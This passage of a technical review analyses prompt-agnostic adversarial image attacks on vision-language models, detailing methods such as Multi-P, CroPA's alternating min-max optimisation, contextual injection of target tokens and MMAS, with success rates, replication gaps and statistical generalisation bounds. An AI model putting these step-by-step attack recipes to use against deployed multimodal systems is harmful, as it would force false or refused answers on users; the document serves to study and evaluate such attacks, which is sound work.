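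Mittal and colleagues suggest that the models differ because the image's influence fades as the answer gets longer in OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, whereas BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP integrate the image early and continue to use it throughout. They don't test this explanation in isolation, and it fits the caption results poorly, since the target "unknown" is a single word and leaves little time for the image's influence to fade. LLaVA and InstructBLIP also both pass visual tokens to the language model alongside the text, so it is doubtful that they belong in different groups.

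Attacks damage captions more often than they replace them with the chosen reply. In the untargeted test, attacks succeed against captions at a rate of 0.76, the highest of the four kinds, probably because a caption has many words that can change. That measure counts harmless rewording as a success, but Zhang and colleagues used a stricter one. They attacked InstructBLIP using ten random questions, none chosen for captioning, and then asked for a short caption. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 160.5 to 71.4.

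Success rates are higher when the test covers only one topic. Multi-P had a success rate of 84.0% on Bai and colleagues' privacy questions, compared with 70% across Luo and colleagues' four kinds of prompt, on the same BLIP-2 model and with a list of shadow prompts of about the same length. Part of the difference is because some of the privacy questions in the test were also on the list.

When Bai and colleagues ran Multi-P on harmless questions as well as privacy questions, success on the privacy questions rose to 88.5%. The share of harmless questions that still got essentially the original answer fell only from 82.0% to 77.8%. This small drop is surprising, because the harmless questions come from Luo and colleagues' pool of general questions, on which an attack using ten prompts had succeeded 68% of the time. Privacy questions may have dominated the optimisation. The scoring may also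 matter, because Bai and colleagues count an answer as unchanged if its text is similar enough to the original, and two different short answers might pass that test.

ImageProtector is weakest on TextVQA, whose questions ask about writing inside the picture. With general shadow questions, the average refusal rate over six models was 0.80 on TextVQA, compared with 0.90 on the CelebA faces, 0.87 on GQA and 0.86 on VQAv2. TextVQA also had the lowest rate, 0.91, when the owner knew the exact question, so the use of general questions isn't the only cause. But on Qwen2.5-VL, the TextVQA rate fell from 0.97 with the exact question to 0.74 with the general ones. The general questions include one about text in the image, but one question on a topic evidently doesn't protect against all the others on that topic.

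Shao and colleagues suggest that refusal rates are highest for questions about faces because developers train models to treat faces as sensitive, which would make a refusal easier to trigger. They don't test this explanation, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Phi-4-multimodal refused 81% of the questions about faces and 87% of those from VQAv2.

### The same question in a different context

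A perturbation can also fail when the question stays the same but other material comes before it. OpenFlamingo accepts example images with text to show the model what sort of answer the user wants. Luo and colleagues optimised their images without examples, then tested them with two. Multi-P's overall success fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Success fell most on classification, from 0.64 to 0.50, and only from 0.86 to 0.81 on image-specific questions.

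Luo and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the conditions under which the model generates its answer. That is true, but it restates what they changed without showing which part matters. The examples add both text and unaltered images, and the visual tokens from those images may weaken the influence of the perturbed one. Testing text-only examples would help separate the effect of the text from that of the images.

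Earlier turns in a conversation play a similar role. ImageProtector's refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% when the same question was repeated, so a change of wording can't be the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the fall to the longer context, but length alone can't explain it, because the rate fell by less than 5% over the same number of rounds when the shadow questions closely resembled the real one. A longer context seems to do the most harm when the perturbation was only loosely matched to the question.

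The model's own replies might also contribute. With the general list, the model is more likely to answer normally in the first round, and that answer stays in the context, where it could make another normal answer more likely. Shao and colleagues propose adding more varied questions and whole conversations to the optimisation, but they haven't tried it. Their test also repeats a single question, whereas a real user would normally ask something new at each turn, which would move both the wording and the context away from the shadow prompts.

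## What can a finite set of prompts guarantee about all the others?

The plateaus in these experiments come from particular models and lists, so they don't settle whether a finite list could ever guarantee anything about prompts outside it. One argument that it couldn't starts from the number of possible prompts. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, different strings of ten tokens. A list of fifty shadow prompts, or even fifty million, would include a negligible fraction of them.

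Ten tokens is a realistic length for a question. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average text length of 6.21 for VQAv2, presumably in words, and a word can take more than one token. Even with only six tokens, there are about 10²⁷ possible strings.

A list of prompts can be informative even if it covers only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁵ possible strings. Sampling error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 200 million voters as in one of 2 million. Most of the 10⁴⁵ strings are also gibberish that no user will ever type. But a list of prompts, like a poll, can be badly misleading if it isn't representative, and it can't show that an attack works on every prompt.

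The calculations that follow apply textbook results to prompt-agnostic images. These applications are original derivations, not published findings about the attacks.

### What a random sample of real queries would show

Suppose an attacker has finished a perturbation and then obtains n queries drawn at random from Q, the distribution of user queries. Each test scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Call the average score p̂ and the true success rate over all of Q p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, gives

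Pr[ |p̂ − p| > t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) ≈ √( 1.84 / n )

| Held-out prompts | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.43 |
| 50 | ±0.19 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 |
| 18,500 | ±0.01 |

The formula does not depend on the number of possible prompts. If the attack succeeds on 45 of 50 random prompts, the attacker can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 0.71. This bound is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any success rate. For a rate near 0.9, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.08 with the same 50 prompts.

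The guarantee covers only what the tester sampled. Shao and colleagues sampled image-question pairs and made a separate perturbation for each image, so their average refusal rate of 0.86 describes the method across many photographs. It could mean that every perturbation works on 86% of questions, or that 86% of the photographs are fully protected and the rest are not protected at all. The owner of one photograph therefore can't tell from the average how well it is protected.

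Repeated tests on one image also add less information than the same number of independent tests. Zhang and colleagues asked fifty questions about each of 32 images, for a total of 1,600 tests, but all fifty tests on an image share a perturbation. If the 1,600 tests were independent, the margin would be 0.03. If each image's average counts as a single observation, the margin is 0.24, although the real uncertainty is probably smaller because averages over fifty questions vary less than single answers.

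### Why the optimisation prompts don't count

An attacker can't apply this formula to the success rate on the shadow prompts, because they chose the perturbation for doing well on those prompts. Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, notes that Hoeffding's inequality covers only a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the inequality assumes independent losses, but the losses on the sample are no longer independent when the choice of predictor depends on the whole sample.

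An attacker might have 1,000 candidate perturbations, each of which succeeds on a random half of all queries. The attacker tries them all on ten shadow prompts and keeps the best. Each candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding on all ten, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. The attacker would then see a perfect score for a perturbation that works on only half of all queries. Zhu gives a similar example with US elections. Among 3,100 counties, one may well have voted for the winner in all 56 presidential elections, but after allowing for the search, we can conclude only that its future error rate is below 31%.

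Uniform convergence is the standard repair. Instead of a margin for one perturbation, it provides a margin that holds for every candidate at once, and therefore for whichever one the attacker picks. With M candidates, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most M times the chance for a single candidate. The margin becomes

t = √( ln(2M/0.05) / 2n )

The margin depends on the logarithm of M, the number of candidates, so choosing among a few candidates widens it only slightly. An attacker who makes 20 finished images and uses 50 held-out prompts to pick the best has a margin of 0.26, compared with 0.19 for a single image.

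Gradient descent, however, chooses from every perturbation within the budget. At 8/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image can change by any of 17 whole numbers, from −8 to +8, so M is 17 to the power of 150,528 and its natural logarithm is about 426,000. With fifty shadow prompts, the margin is 65, although the largest possible error is 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 21 million prompts.

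This isn't evidence that perturbations overfit. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte image-recognition network and finds that even a very loose guarantee would need 28 billion training examples. The number is so large because the calculation treats almost identical networks as unrelated. It ignores the same kind of similarity between perturbations, since two that differ by one level in one pixel will succeed on practically the same prompts. Zhu describes a refinement that counts only distinct patterns of success and failure. Fifty prompts allow at most 2⁵⁰ patterns, however many perturbations there are. But the refined bound helps only if the perturbations can produce far fewer patterns than that, which would be hard to establish for a VLM.

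Fresh held-out prompts avoid this difficulty because the attacker chooses the perturbation before seeing them. They can also reveal problems that the shadow prompts would hide, such as the decline in ImageProtector's refusal rate after 1,500 steps. An attacker who uses the held-out prompts to decide when to stop is again choosing among candidate perturbations, and needs either the wider margin or a second held-out set.

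### When users ask something else

The attacker lacks a random sample of real queries, and the published tests don't use one either. The handwritten test prompts of Luo and colleagues include "Where does the image break traditional compositional rules?" and "If this image were a song title, what would it be?" Testing a thousand prompts like these could give a very precise estimate of the success rate, but only for similar prompts.

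Let P be the distribution of the test prompts. The total variation distance between P and Q is, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains informally, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The attack fails" is one such event, so

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + TV(P, Q)

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives a bound of this form for classifiers and credits it to Ben-David and colleagues (2010).

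In an invented example, 80% of user queries are of the types in the test and 20% are of a type that the test left out. The attack succeeds on 0.9 of the familiar types and 0.3 of the unseen type. Its success rate with users is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

A test on the familiar types alone would give an estimate of 0.90. Adding more prompts of those types would shrink the margin of error, to about 0.001 with a million prompts, but wouldn't correct the 12-point error.

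If the familiar and unseen types share no prompts, the total variation distance is 0.2, and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 0.70. The true minimum in this example is 0.72, reached if the attack fails on every query of the unseen type. The bound can be much further off for larger shifts. If every user query were of the unseen type, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, although the attack would still succeed 30% of the time. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows errors to fall anywhere, whereas a real model may be able to fail only in certain patterns.

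The numbers in the example are plausible. Based on Multi-P's results on OpenFlamingo, a tester who tried only image-specific questions would report a success rate of 0.86, but if a fifth of the real queries asked for captions, the rate would be 0.75.

An attacker can't calculate the total variation distance without knowing Q. An attacker who had a random sample of user queries could test the image on them and wouldn't need the bound. The mixture calculation still shows that the share of queries belonging to unseen types matters, as does the success rate on those types. Adding forty more questions of a familiar type doesn't change that share and may do little to raise the success rate on unseen types.

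### One failure is enough

Even a perfect sample of user queries can justify calling an attack "prompt-agnostic" only if the term means that the attack works on most queries, not on every possible one.

Even if the attack succeeds on all fifty held-out prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 6%. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which equals 0.05 when f = 0.058. University of Washington lecture notes use this expression to bound the chance that a bad predictor looks perfect. A perfect score on 1,000 tests lowers the figure to 0.3%, but no finite number of tests brings it to zero.

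A 6% chance that a question gets a proper answer could matter a great deal to the owner of a private photograph. A stranger who asks ten independently chosen questions would have a 46% chance of getting at least one proper answer.

If someone deliberately searches for prompts on which the perturbation fails, its average performance across ordinary users no longer describes the risk. Random testing would almost certainly miss a prompt that appears once in a billion ordinary queries, but a searcher with access to the model might easily find it. One response is min-max optimisation, which adjusts the prompts to make the attacker's task as hard as possible.

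An average success rate below 100% disproves the strong claim for some of the tested images, since one failure is a counterexample. None of the published rates on held-out prompts discussed so far is close enough to 100% to make the claim plausible.

### How many prompts would cover every prompt?

To guarantee success on unlisted prompts without sampling from Q, the attacker needs some assumption that connects them to the listed ones. A natural choice is that similar prompts produce similar losses. A language model turns text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so similarity can mean distance between embeddings. The loss L is K-Lipschitz, in the definition that University of British Columbia lecture notes give, if

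|L(e₁) − L(e₂)| ≤ K · ‖e₁ − e₂‖

for any two embeddings e₁ and e₂. Moving the prompt a small distance can then change the loss only by a limited amount.

Say the attack succeeds whenever the loss is at most 1.5, the optimised image has a loss of at most 0.5 on every shadow prompt, and K is 2. The attack is then guaranteed to succeed on every prompt within a distance r = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 of a shadow prompt. If every possible prompt lies in a ball of radius R = 1, the attacker needs enough shadow prompts for the balls of radius 0.5 around them to cover the larger ball.

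The small balls together must have at least the volume of the large one, and in d dimensions a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. *Packing and Covering Numbers*, a set of lecture notes, proves that there must therefore be at least (R/r)^d small balls. University of Oxford lecture notes state that (3R/r)^d are always enough. In the example, R/r is 2. The table also shows a much easier case, in which each shadow prompt guarantees success over almost the whole range of prompts.

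| Dimension d | Minimum number of prompts, R/r = 1.1 | Minimum number of prompts, R/r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 |
| 4,096 | more than 10¹⁶⁹ | more than 10¹²³³ |

In ten dimensions, the attacker in the example needs between 1,024 and about 60 million prompts, which is a lot but not absurd. Vicuna-7B, the language model in one version of InstructBLIP, uses a vector with 4,096 dimensions for each token. In that many dimensions, the task is hopeless even when R/r is 1.1.

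But 4,096 is probably the wrong dimension. It is too small in one respect, because a ten-token prompt has ten such vectors, or 40,960 numbers, and averaging them into one vector loses the word order. For example, "Is the dog behind the car?" and "Is the car behind the dog?" have the same average, but the model can answer them differently.

In a more important respect, the figure of 10¹²³³ is far too large. There are only about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, so simply listing them all would take far fewer entries. Nearly all of the ball contains no prompts. The prompts that people write occupy a smaller region still, and the loss may barely change in most directions within it. The number of prompts needed depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways that changing the prompt alters the attack's loss.

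Luo and colleagues illustrate coverage but don't measure the effective dimension. They average the token vectors of each prompt, use t-SNE to plot the averages in two dimensions, and draw ellipses around the regions that different sets of prompts cover. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve areas, so the size of an ellipse is a poor measure of how much of the original space the prompts cover. Without an estimate of the effective dimension, we can't use the covering argument to tell whether a list of fifty prompts is nearly sufficient or far too short.

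An attack that uses fewer prompts than the covering number could still work on every prompt, for reasons that smoothness doesn't capture. The covering number is what a proof from smoothness alone requires.

### The precedent of universal image perturbations

Research on image classifiers is a good test of these arguments because the same problem arose there with the roles reversed. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one perturbation that would change a classifier's label for most photographs. They couldn't optimise over all photographs, so they used a sample.

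Their algorithm goes through the sample one image at a time. If the current perturbation already changes the image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to the perturbation and projects the result back into the budget. It keeps making passes through the sample until the perturbation changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

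Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbations from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on 50,000 others. The perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

| Classifier | The 10,000 images used | 50,000 unseen images |
|---|---|---|
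| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 |

The largest gap is 1.9 points, so the counting argument and a naive covering argument are both wrong here. They imply that a finite sample can't generalise, because there are vastly more than 10⁴⁵ possible photographs and each has more than 100,000 colour values.

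The sample still has to be large enough. With 500 images, the perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled only a little over 30% of unseen images. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), which trains a network to produce the perturbation, reports fooling rates on a ResNet-101 classifier of 17.1% with 50 training images and 80.2% with a fifth of the training set.

Better optimisation has since reduced the number of images needed. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020), an attack trained on 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 60% of unseen images, although it also shifts pixels sideways, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) reports fooling rates of about 90% on AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 with 500 images, close to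 its results with 10,000. It also finds that adding images stops helping beyond a certain number. As with prompts, the optimisation method can cause such a plateau as much as the sample can.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also investigated why a sample of images is enough. For each of many images, they computed the smallest change that would alter CaffeNet's label. These changes had a lot in common. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single small perturbation could have worked for all the images. A random perturbation from the space spanned by the 100 most important shared directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, while a random perturbation of the same size not restricted to that space fooled 10%. The optimised perturbation fooled 85%, so the shared directions explain part of its success and the choice among them explains the rest. The number 100 was the researchers' choice,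 not an estimate of the effective dimension.

This precedent applies only partly to shadow prompts, for two reasons. First, the sample and the test images both came from ImageNet, so the sampling assumption behind Hoeffding's inequality roughly held. An attacker who asks GPT-4 for fifty questions can't assume that they resemble a random sample of users' prompts. Second, the attack was untargeted, and its perturbations mostly pushed images towards a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen in advance, whereas an attacker who needs the model to answer "unknown" can't settle for whichever wrong answer is easiest to produce.

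Researchers could run the same analysis on prompts. They could take one photograph and several thousand real user queries, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for each query, and count how many shared directions account for most of the variation. If a few dozen were enough, a well-chosen list of about that many prompts might cover most users. If the count kept rising as they added queries, even a longer list would leave out queries whose gradients point in new directions.

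## Does it help to change the prompts adversarially during optimisation?

Adding more shadow prompts soon stops helping, and random tests can miss prompts on which a perturbation fails. CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack), with which Luo and colleagues outperformed plain averaging (Multi-P), searches for difficult prompts while optimising the image. It adjusts the pixels to make the chosen reply more likely, and adjusts the shadow prompts to make that reply less likely.

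### How CroPA works

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts, and words can't. But the attacker can shift the numbers in a prompt's embeddings as finely as they like. Let e be the embeddings of a shadow prompt and s the shift that CroPA adds to them. As before, δ is the image perturbation and L is the loss for the chosen reply. The objective is

min over δ of [ max over s of L(x + δ, e + s) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

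For a given image, the inner maximum is the loss under the shift s that increases it most. The attacker looks for the image that minimises this worst-case loss. Multi-P is the special case in which s is always zero.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so CroPA alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw one shadow prompt from the list, with whatever shift it has built up so far.
2. Run the model on the altered image and the shifted prompt, and compute the loss.
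3. Move every pixel value one signed step that lowers the loss, and project back into the perturbation budget.
4. After every N image steps, also move the current prompt's embeddings one signed step that raises the loss, and keep the result for the next time this prompt comes up.

An untargeted attack reverses both directions. The attacker discards all the shifts when the optimisation ends. A real user types ordinary text, so Luo and colleagues test the finished image with unshifted prompts.

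The number N matters because the two searches can destabilise each other. A variant that updates the prompt at every step reached 0.71 on OpenFlamingo, slightly below the 0.74 reached with slower prompt updates, and it was sensitive to the size of the prompt step. Luo and colleagues tried five sizes. The loss never settled with the largest, 0.01, while the next largest, 0.001, gave the highest success rate even though its final loss wasn't the lowest. Their explanation is that larger steps make the prompts oppose the attack more strongly, which keeps the loss up but forces the image to improve.

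The objective limits δ but not s, so the step size and number of updates determine how far a prompt can move. If the variant runs for 1,900 steps with ten prompts and a step size of 0.001, each prompt gets about 190 updates, so no number in its embeddings can move by more than about 0.19.

### An inconsistency in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode in the paper doesn't match this description. It computes the image and prompt gradients at the original prompt instead of the shifted one. Code that followed it literally would update the shifted prompt but never use it in a loss, so every image step would be an ordinary Multi-P step. In the paper's prose, both perturbations enter the forward pass and start from random values, whereas the pseudocode starts from the clean image and prompt.

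The printed gradients are very probably a notation error. The experiments can't have followed the printed pseudocode, because CroPA would then have scored the same as Multi-P, apart from chance differences. Mittal and colleagues reprint the pseudocode with the same two gradients, but when they ran the original code, they also found a clear difference between the methods.

### Large gains on questions, small gains on captions

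The table shows success rates with ten shadow prompts, a budget of 16/255 and the target "unknown", as Luo and colleagues report them.

| Kind of prompt | OpenFlamingo, Multi-P | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, Multi-P | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Image-specific question | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Classification | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
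| Caption | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On OpenFlamingo, CroPA cuts the failure rate from 33% to 8% on general questions, but only from 69% to 66% on caption requests. This weakness seems specific to OpenFlamingo, since on BLIP-2 CroPA helps as much with caption requests as with the others.

CroPA does better with five prompts than Multi-P does with a hundred. It reached 0.70 on OpenFlamingo and 0.82 on BLIP-2, compared with 0.60 and 0.69 for Multi-P. CroPA also improves slowly as prompts are added, reaching 0.77 and 0.92 with a hundred. On OpenFlamingo's caption requests, it reached 0.44 with a hundred prompts, so a longer list still improves results beyond what CroPA achieves by changing ten prompts adversarially.

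The gain depends heavily on the target text. It was 24 points for "not sure", 14 for "I am sorry" and 2 for "I do not know".

With a tighter perturbation budget, CroPA can do worse than Multi-P on some tasks. At 8/255 on OpenFlamingo, its overall success rate was higher (0.45 against 0.39), but its rates were lower on classification (0.48 against 0.56) and captioning (0.03 against 0.06). If the perturbation can barely produce the target reply for the listed prompts, making those prompts harder may use up pixel changes that would have helped with other prompts.

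CroPA passed an overall rate of 0.6 after about 500 steps, while Multi-P took more than 1,000, so CroPA's advantage doesn't come from a longer run. Even so, Mittal and colleagues needed over six hours to attack 50 images with CroPA on a 48-gigabyte graphics card, or about seven minutes per image.

### What the reproduction confirmed

Mittal and colleagues repeated the OpenFlamingo experiments for six target texts, and CroPA beat Multi-P overall on every one. For "unknown", CroPA scored 0.77 and Multi-P scored 0.61, close to the original figures. Because they used the original code, their results confirm that it produces the published pattern, but don't show that someone could rebuild the method from the paper. The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP needed substantial repairs before it would run.

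In a replication of CroPA, the caption figure was 0.42, eight points above the original. If two laboratories can differ by eight points with the same code and model, the three-point gain that the original paper reports on captions means very little. In the replication, the overall rate rose smoothly during optimisation, but the rates for individual kinds of request rose and fell erratically.

The two groups disagree most on the test described earlier, in which two example images come before the user's prompt. The figures are again for OpenFlamingo and "unknown".

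| Test | Luo and colleagues, Multi-P | Luo and colleagues, CroPA | Mittal and colleagues, Multi-P | Mittal and colleagues, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, no examples | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Overall, two examples | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Captions, no examples | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Captions, two examples | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In the original experiment, adding the examples lowered CroPA's score by four points and Multi-P's by eight, which suggests that CroPA's images are less affected by a changed context. In the repetition, CroPA's score fell by eleven points and Multi-P's by four. Mittal and colleagues list this claim as reproduced and describe CroPA as more robust to a wider context, but their figures support only the narrower claim that CroPA still scores higher after the examples are added. With examples in the context, neither method forced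 the chosen reply to more than 3% of their caption requests.

### Does CroPA cover more of the prompt space?

Luo and colleagues think the shifted prompts help because they spread over a larger region of the embedding space than the originals, so the image has to work across all of it. Their evidence is the t-SNE plot of averaged embeddings described earlier. The shifted prompts hardly overlap with the originals in that plot, and the ellipse around the originals and their shifted versions is larger than the one around the originals and a second set of real prompts.

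Areas in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and averaging a prompt's token embeddings understates changes to single words. "Can you see a bus in the image?" and "Can you see a mailbox in the image?" differ in one word out of eight, so their averages differ by only about an eighth of the distance between the embeddings of "bus" and "mailbox". If CroPA shifts all the tokens of a prompt in a similar direction, the average shifts by the full amount. A small change to every token can therefore move a prompt further in the plot than replacing one word.

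Luo and colleagues also converted the shifted embeddings back into text by finding the nearest token to each one, which was always the original token. They take this as support for coverage, since it shows that CroPA trains the image on points that no written prompt can reach, so no list of prompts could replace CroPA.

But no user can reach those points either, because a user's text always enters the model through the ordinary token embeddings. Success at a point between them is therefore no use in itself. The result also shows that CroPA stays close to the prompts it started from, since a shift that turned "bus" into "train" would have changed the nearest token. CroPA explores ten small neighbourhoods, and the prompts that users will send lie outside them. Even an exact solution of the min-max problem would guarantee nothing about those prompts, and alternating gradient steps don't guarantee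 an exact solution.

### Or does it make the image less sensitive to wording?

CroPA may instead act as a regulariser, a constraint that steers optimisation towards solutions that generalise better. This would work even if the shifts don't resemble real prompts, as long as they penalise images whose effect depends on the exact prompt.

An invented example with one embedding number shows how. At the listed prompt, perturbation A has a loss of 0.2 and perturbation B has a loss of 0.5. Moving away from that prompt, A's loss rises by 3 per unit of distance and B's by 0.5. Multi-P looks only at the listed prompt and prefers A. If CroPA can shift the prompt by 0.3 in either direction, the worst-case losses are

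A: 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.10

B: 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65

so CroPA prefers B. At a real prompt one unit away, which CroPA never visited, A's loss is 3.2 and B's is 1.0, provided that both keep rising at the same rate.

The same calculation works approximately for many embedding numbers and small shifts. If no number may move by more than r, the worst-case loss is roughly

L(x + δ, e) + r · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of L with respect to e)

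The second term measures how sensitive the loss is to the prompt. Minimising the total favours an image that produces the chosen reply and whose loss changes little when the prompt changes slightly.

Results with a single shadow prompt fit this account well. On BLIP-2, shifting one prompt raised the success rate from 0.32 to 0.58 on captions and from 0.45 to 0.65 on classification. An image that still works after small changes to one prompt may depend little on the text, in which case it would also work with very different prompts, even though variations on one prompt can't cover every kind of request. The poor caption results on OpenFlamingo may show the limit of this effect, since an image that works despite small changes to a question won't necessarily work with a very different prompt.

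The shifts may also limit the kind of overfitting that Shao and colleagues suspected in ImageProtector's longer runs. CroPA keeps the loss up, so later steps can still improve the perturbation.

Luo and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations. Replacing the adversarial shifts with random ones of the same size would show whether searching for the worst direction matters. Choosing the hardest prompt from a large pool of real ones at each step would show whether covering real prompts works better than using shifts that don't correspond to any real text. The regularisation account predicts that the loss of CroPA's images varies less between held-out prompts, which is easy to measure. For now, regularisation fits the evidence better than coverage, mainly because the shifted prompts stay so close to their originals.

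### Steering the image features as well

Mittal and colleagues extended CroPA in three ways. First, to make the perturbation transfer across images, they optimised it over several photographs while blending other pictures into them. This raised the untargeted success rate on new photographs from 0.44 to 0.71. The other two extensions use a picture of the target. If the target text is "bomb", they generate a picture of a bomb with Stable Diffusion XL.

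One way to use this picture is to change where the search begins. Before running CroPA, they adjust the photograph until the vision encoder's features for it resemble those for the generated picture. For the target "unknown" on BLIP-2, they report a gain from 0.77 to 0.90 overall and from 0.42 to 0.93 on captions. But the CroPA figures in that comparison match the ones they report for OpenFlamingo to four decimal places, as do those for "I am sorry", so the comparison seems to mix two models. Luo and colleagues found 0.86 for CroPA on BLIP-2, and against that baseline the overall gain for "unknown" would be only about four points.

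The other three targets, "bomb", "very good" and "too late", don't have this problem. The new starting point raised their average overall rate from 0.84 to 0.91 and their average caption rate from 0.76 to 0.94.

The other way is to add a term to the loss that compares the value vectors of the altered photograph with those of the generated picture. Value vectors carry the content that the encoder's attention layers pass between parts of an image. For "bomb", the added term raised the overall rate from 0.84 to 0.97 on BLIP-2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 on OpenFlamingo, and captions again gained most. The printed formula has the wrong sign and would push the photograph away from the generated picture, but the text describes pulling it closer, and the results agree with the text.

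Either way, the extra guidance from the picture acts on the vision encoder, which doesn't read the prompt in these models. The biggest gains came on captions, which suggests that CroPA didn't change the image's features strongly enough for that task. Harder versions of the same questions don't strengthen that change.

### Putting the target into the context

*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of what goes wrong, finding that CroPA's images keep much of their original meaning. For example, BLIP-2 was asked to categorise a horse picture optimised towards the target "poison", and it replied that the horse was eating the poison.

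Their method, the Contextual Injection Attack (CIA), uses the fact that a language model computes a prediction for the next token at every position in its input, including those occupied by visual tokens. Normally nobody looks at the predictions there. CIA raises the probability of the target at all of them, with the loss

0.36 × (loss at the image positions) + 0.24 × (loss at the text positions) + 0.40 × (loss on the reply)

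The target is a single word such as "dog" at the image positions and a false description such as "This image shows a dog" at the text positions. The attacker still changes only the pixels, aiming to make the model treat the whole context as being about a dog before it starts to answer.

Across 21 target words on BLIP-2, CIA had a success rate of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for CroPA and 0.47 for Multi-P. It did best on everyday objects, at 0.93, and less well on words that are hard to picture, such as "sure" and "sorry". For "bad" it reached only 0.37, compared with CroPA's 0.63. Using only the image positions gave 0.49 and using only the text positions gave 0.45, so almost all of CIA's advantage over Multi-P depends on combining them. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the combination works so much better than either one alone.

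Their tests also show that CroPA doesn't always beat plain averaging (Multi-P). On LLaVA, CroPA's success rate for everyday objects was 0.53, while Multi-P's was 0.68.

Mittal and colleagues later ran CIA as a baseline and got nearly the opposite ranking. The table gives both groups' overall success rates on BLIP-2 for the target "bomb".

| Tested by | CroPA | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.94 |
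| Mittal and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Each group got the better result for the method it was developing. The 52-point gap for CIA is too large to blame on chance or small differences in the test prompts. CIA depends on settings that a second group could easily get wrong. Replacing the "@" characters that fill the text positions with "!" raised its average from 0.84 to 0.89. Yang and colleagues, in turn, report weak results for the methods they compare against. For "unknown" on BLIP-2, they give CroPA a rate of 0.56, while its inventors report 0.86, higher than CIA's own 0.82. There is no good reason to rank one method above the other until a group with no stake in either runs both.

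### A prompt perturbation that helps the attack

A learnable prompt perturbation isn't always an opponent. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* optimises one perturbation for images and another for prompt embeddings, in a method called MMAS. It looks like CroPA, but its objective is

min over δ and s of L(x + δ, e + s)

plus a term meant to make the two perturbations work together. Here the shift makes the chosen reply more likely. This matters for a prompt-agnostic attack, because an image optimised alongside helpful text may come to depend on it.

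The paper contradicts itself by saying, in one sentence, that the text perturbation applies only during training and that the final attack uses it on every prompt. If the final attack does use it, the attacker must be able to alter the user's text inside the model, which makes the problem different and much easier. Leaving the text perturbation out of the attack lowered the average score on LLaVA from 0.87 to 0.69, and the score on general questions from 0.85 to 0.44. The image alone is therefore a much weaker attack than the headline results suggest.

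Most of those scores measure how similar the model's reply is in meaning to the target, "I am sorry", rather than how often the attack succeeds, and unaltered images already score between 0.34 and 0.47. The comparison with CroPA does use success rates, 0.89 against 0.83 on OpenFlamingo, but one of the two attacks may control the text and the other doesn't.

The main results cover four models on three datasets. In nine of the twelve combinations, MMAS beats the next-best method by exactly 0.050 on all four kinds of request. Separate measurements would almost never agree this precisely, so the figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

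### The mirror case: fixed text and unknown images

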